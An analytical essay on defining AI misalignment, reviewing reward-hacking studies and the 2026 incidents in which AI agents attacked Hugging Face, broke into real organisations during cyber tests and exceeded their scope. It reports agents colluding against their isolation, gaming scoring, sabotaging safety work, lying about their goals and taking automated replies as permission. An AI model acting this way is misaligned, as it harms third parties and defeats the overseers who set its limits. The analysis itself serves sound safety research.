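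Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting as an agent. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as alarming stories, so we can't tell whether removing the alarming stories caused the fall from 45% to 31%.

The differences partly survived post-training, which was the same for all four models and included training on safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with good examples chose it 9% of the time. But the model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI now chose it less often than the ordinary model.

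Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct later if the model has seen plenty of it. Similarly, Rathi and Radford cite several earlier studies in which models that had read more toxic language were better at recognising it, so developers could train them more reliably to avoid it. If this is right, removing all examples of bad behaviour from the pretraining data could make a model harder to correct.

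Removing knowledge of a subject may work differently. Rathi and Radford trained their medically filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained with medical words blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with whole documents removed did badly and also refused many harmless questions. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy when a model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to separate because its words also appear in harmless sentences. Hacking may be more like toxic language, since a request to attack a program can use much the same words as a request to repair it.

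### Rewarded cheating

A model can also learn to behave badly from its own attempts, without harmful examples to imitate. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong information or writing flawed code. It became misaligned too, and the effect was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

That reward was for bad answers. In more realistic cases, the reward is for success, and the model finds a dishonest way to earn it. For example, it might make a programming task's automatic test report a pass without solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, although it doesn't involve breaking into computers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in the company's own training environments. As Evans described the result to Qureshi, a model that learned to cheat on coding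 tasks became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real collection of code, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was reward, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

The experiment included some text about misconduct, because the researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat. But cheating on a test is very different from deceiving users or sabotaging research, and the training rewarded the model for passing the tests.

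Dubiński and colleagues report that the broader misalignment fell by 75–90% when the Anthropic team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This resembles the control with insecure code for a legitimate purpose. The model did much the same thing with or without permission, but with permission it was no longer disobeying anyone. Ordinary safety training was less reliable. It removed the misalignment from conversations, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

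At least one experiment on cheating found narrower effects. Betley and colleagues told their reviewers that OpenAI had trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and that it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore lead to other bad conduct, but how broad the effect is seems to depend on the model and the details of its training.

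### Which definition fits the results

These experiments count against calling a model misaligned because of its training data. The same insecure code had different effects depending on who asked for it, and 90 harmless facts did more damage than 476 cybersecurity examples appear to have done. A definition based on training data would misclassify several of these models. It would also make "harmful material causes misalignment" true by definition, when it is a testable claim that has turned out to be only partly right.

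A lack of refusals does not work as a general definition of misalignment either. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but was malicious to innocent users. The model trained to comply with harmful requests was not malicious to them, yet a test that only measured refusals would have flagged it instead of the insecure-code model.

The results best fit a definition based on conduct, in which a misaligned model does harmful things that its developers or users did not intend. Of the three definitions, only this one identifies what changed in the insecure-code model but not in its controls. It is most useful when it includes how often the model does these things and under what conditions. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversation behaves well on one test but gives misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time on another, so calling it "aligned"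 or "misaligned" is accurate only if the test is specified.

Some disagreements will remain because they are about what "misaligned" means. A model that helps a criminal does what its user wants but its developer forbids, and people can reasonably call that either misalignment or misuse. The insecure code is also a borderline case, because Betley and colleagues wanted their model to write it but the users in the examples did not. The praise for Nazis is a clearer case, because nobody wanted it. Writers also differ on whether "misaligned" implies that a model has aims of its own. Betley and colleagues sensibly claimed only that their model behaved harmfully, for which the evidence is much stronger.

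The evidence that matters for a claim about hacking depends on how "misaligned" is defined. A model that builds an exploit because an authorised tester asked for one has only shown that it is able to. An agent that attacks a company outside its assignment, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face, has acted against its instructions, whether or not its training data included hacking manuals. To show that harmful text caused such conduct, researchers would have to train the same agent without the text and see whether it still attacked.

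## Applying the tests to the intrusions of 2026

Nobody has published that experiment for any of the break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026. Investigators have worked from records of what the agents did and what they wrote while reasoning. They can answer some questions about an incident much better than others from these records, so it helps to ask each question separately.

- Could the model do it, and what explains that ability? A successful break-in answers only the first half. The second half requires a comparison of models with different training.
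- What had people told the model to do, and had they misled it about its setting? Attacking a real company that the instructions call a simulation is a different failure from attacking one the model knows is real.
- Which safeguards had the testers switched off? Some are part of the model's training, while others are separate programs that watch it.
- Did the model go beyond its instructions, and for what apparent reason?
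- What evidence links any of this to the training data? Rewards during training could also be responsible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

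The agents clearly could break in, but the report doesn't show where that ability came from, partly because OpenAI removed some details of how it trained the research model. Some of the ability also came from working as a group, which a benchmark score for one agent would not have measured. Agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of success to get information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar skill probably could not have achieved some of the results.

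The prompt clearly told each agent to exploit one program through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in anyway. They expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

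OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the separate programs that block hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But GPT-5.6 Sol was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply with every request, and as far as they know the research model wasn't either. Switching off the classifiers therefore helps explain why nothing stopped the agents, but it doesn't explain why they attacked.

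Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass anyway.

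OpenAI had not set up such a judge, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, OpenAI says none of this effort improved the agents' scores.

In October, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying Fortune's reporting, described the attack as an attempt to hide cheating. This is compatible with METR's finding, because the agents were studying the scoring to get around a check for cheating. In both accounts, the attack looks like reward hacking that led to a real break-in. There is little sign that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

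The evidence for this account of the motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

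### The three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. According to their prompts, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

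All three models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for released models. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the incidents from the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw. The table includes those results.

| Model | Outcome | Reaction to signs that the target was real | Result of the re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
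| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked one company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued | Attacked significantly less often when given clues that the attack was unauthorised |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Wrote that this would be wrong on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation | Continued when the evidence was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous |
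| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real | Continued in most re-runs |

Anthropic said Opus 4.7 caused the most serious impact, although the company had tried to reduce that model's cyber ability during training. The attempt may still have succeeded, since the models used only basic techniques and none of the breaches required a complex exploit. A model that has been made worse at difficult attacks may still be able to enter a badly protected system, and reducing its skill doesn't necessarily make it less likely to try.

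Anthropic first judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had received false information about their setting, and Anthropic argued that this led them to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. This explanation was always weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real.

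The re-runs led Anthropic to change its verdict. It now says that the models' reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also says that they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. For example, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier context, and they were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also acknowledges that it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

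I find the second verdict more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own explanations. The misconfiguration still matters, since Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the machines had been isolated. But it explains only how the models reached real systems, not what they did there.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. It dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not yet studied it in the same depth as the other three. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

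### A rate of conduct and a level of ability

AISI tested how often models attack systems without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

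These percentages describe conduct in one set of situations, so their ratio of 4.6 does not measure how much better Astra is at hacking than Sol. On CyScenarioBench, where the model's task is to attack, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol, a ratio of 2.2.

Ability can still affect a rate of conduct, because an attack counts as completed only if the model is able to finish it. The invented figures below show how two different causes could produce nearly the same rates as AISI found.

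| Model | Runs in which it attempts an attack | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 30% | 97% | 29.1% |
| Sol, if it is less able | 30% | 21% | 6.3% |
| Sol, if it attacks less often | 6.5% | 97% | 6.3% |

In the second row, Sol is as willing to attack as Astra but usually fails, and in the third it is as able but rarely tries. Testers have to count attempts as well as completed attacks to tell these two cases apart. AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so greater skill at finishing attacks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

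In a later AISI test, by contrast, the models were ordered to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders opposed them. The test still measures ability, but success on an assigned attack doesn't show how often Astra would attack without being asked.

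How often a model exceeds its limits also depends heavily on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. AISI's simulation put the two models in the opposite order. Both results could be correct, since a model may have learned to respect limits in one kind of situation but not in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable across settings.

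Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that only counted requests for permission would have made Astra look like the most careful of the three. AISI cautions that a model may behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation.

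Anthropic's tests show that a model's conduct can improve without it getting worse at hacking. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although Mythos 5.1 took complete control of more targets than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test.

### Were these models misaligned?

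None of the published investigations fully describes the models' training data, so they cannot show whether the models were "misaligned", if that word means trained on harmful material.

A definition based on weak refusals doesn't fit much better. These models failed by attacking other systems, not by accepting the task, since the testers had asked them all to hack. ITWeb notes that a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but they were refusing requests from other agents, and a test that uses harmful requests from users would not measure that.

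Under the definition based on conduct, the Hugging Face attack is a clear case of misalignment because the agents knew it was outside their task and did it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic's incidents are less clear because the models were trying to complete their exercises and had received false information. Of the three, Mythos 5 is the strongest case of misalignment and the one that most concerns Anthropic. The research model is the weakest case judged by the incident alone, since it stopped by itself, but the re-runs suggest that it did so partly by luck.

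People who accept that the conduct was misaligned still disagree about what it means. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. ITWeb objects to the word "rogue", because the agents had no money or computers of their own and could not have kept themselves running. These views are mostly compatible, because an agent can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. None of the investigations found that the models pursued power or independence for its own sake.

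### What links the conduct to training

No published finding links these intrusions to text about hacking. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the agents' behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. They mention that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Some of the conduct therefore began before the July tests, but this doesn't show which data or rewards produced it.

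Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, so the practice tasks probably weren't rewarding the behaviour directly. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the behaviour. This is evidence that post-training can change such behaviour, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

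Rewards are a plausible cause in OpenAI's case. Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how OpenAI scored the July test. An agent that admitted failure received the same failing mark as one caught cheating, so an agent with an impossible task could not lower its mark by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour. The scoring could explain why cheating was attractive in this test, but not the agents' strong drive to pass it, which presumably came from earlier training.

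The most relevant experiment is Anthropic's on rewarded cheating, which Financiarul also describes at second hand. After researchers repeatedly rewarded the model for shortcuts, it became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This behaviour resembles the July attack quite closely, and the researchers produced it by changing what they rewarded. That does not prove that OpenAI's agents learned their behaviour in the same way.

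To find out, investigators would need to run the models and examine how their developers trained them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have this kind of access, including the ability to analyse training data. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic does not say in its summary whether that access extends to the training data.
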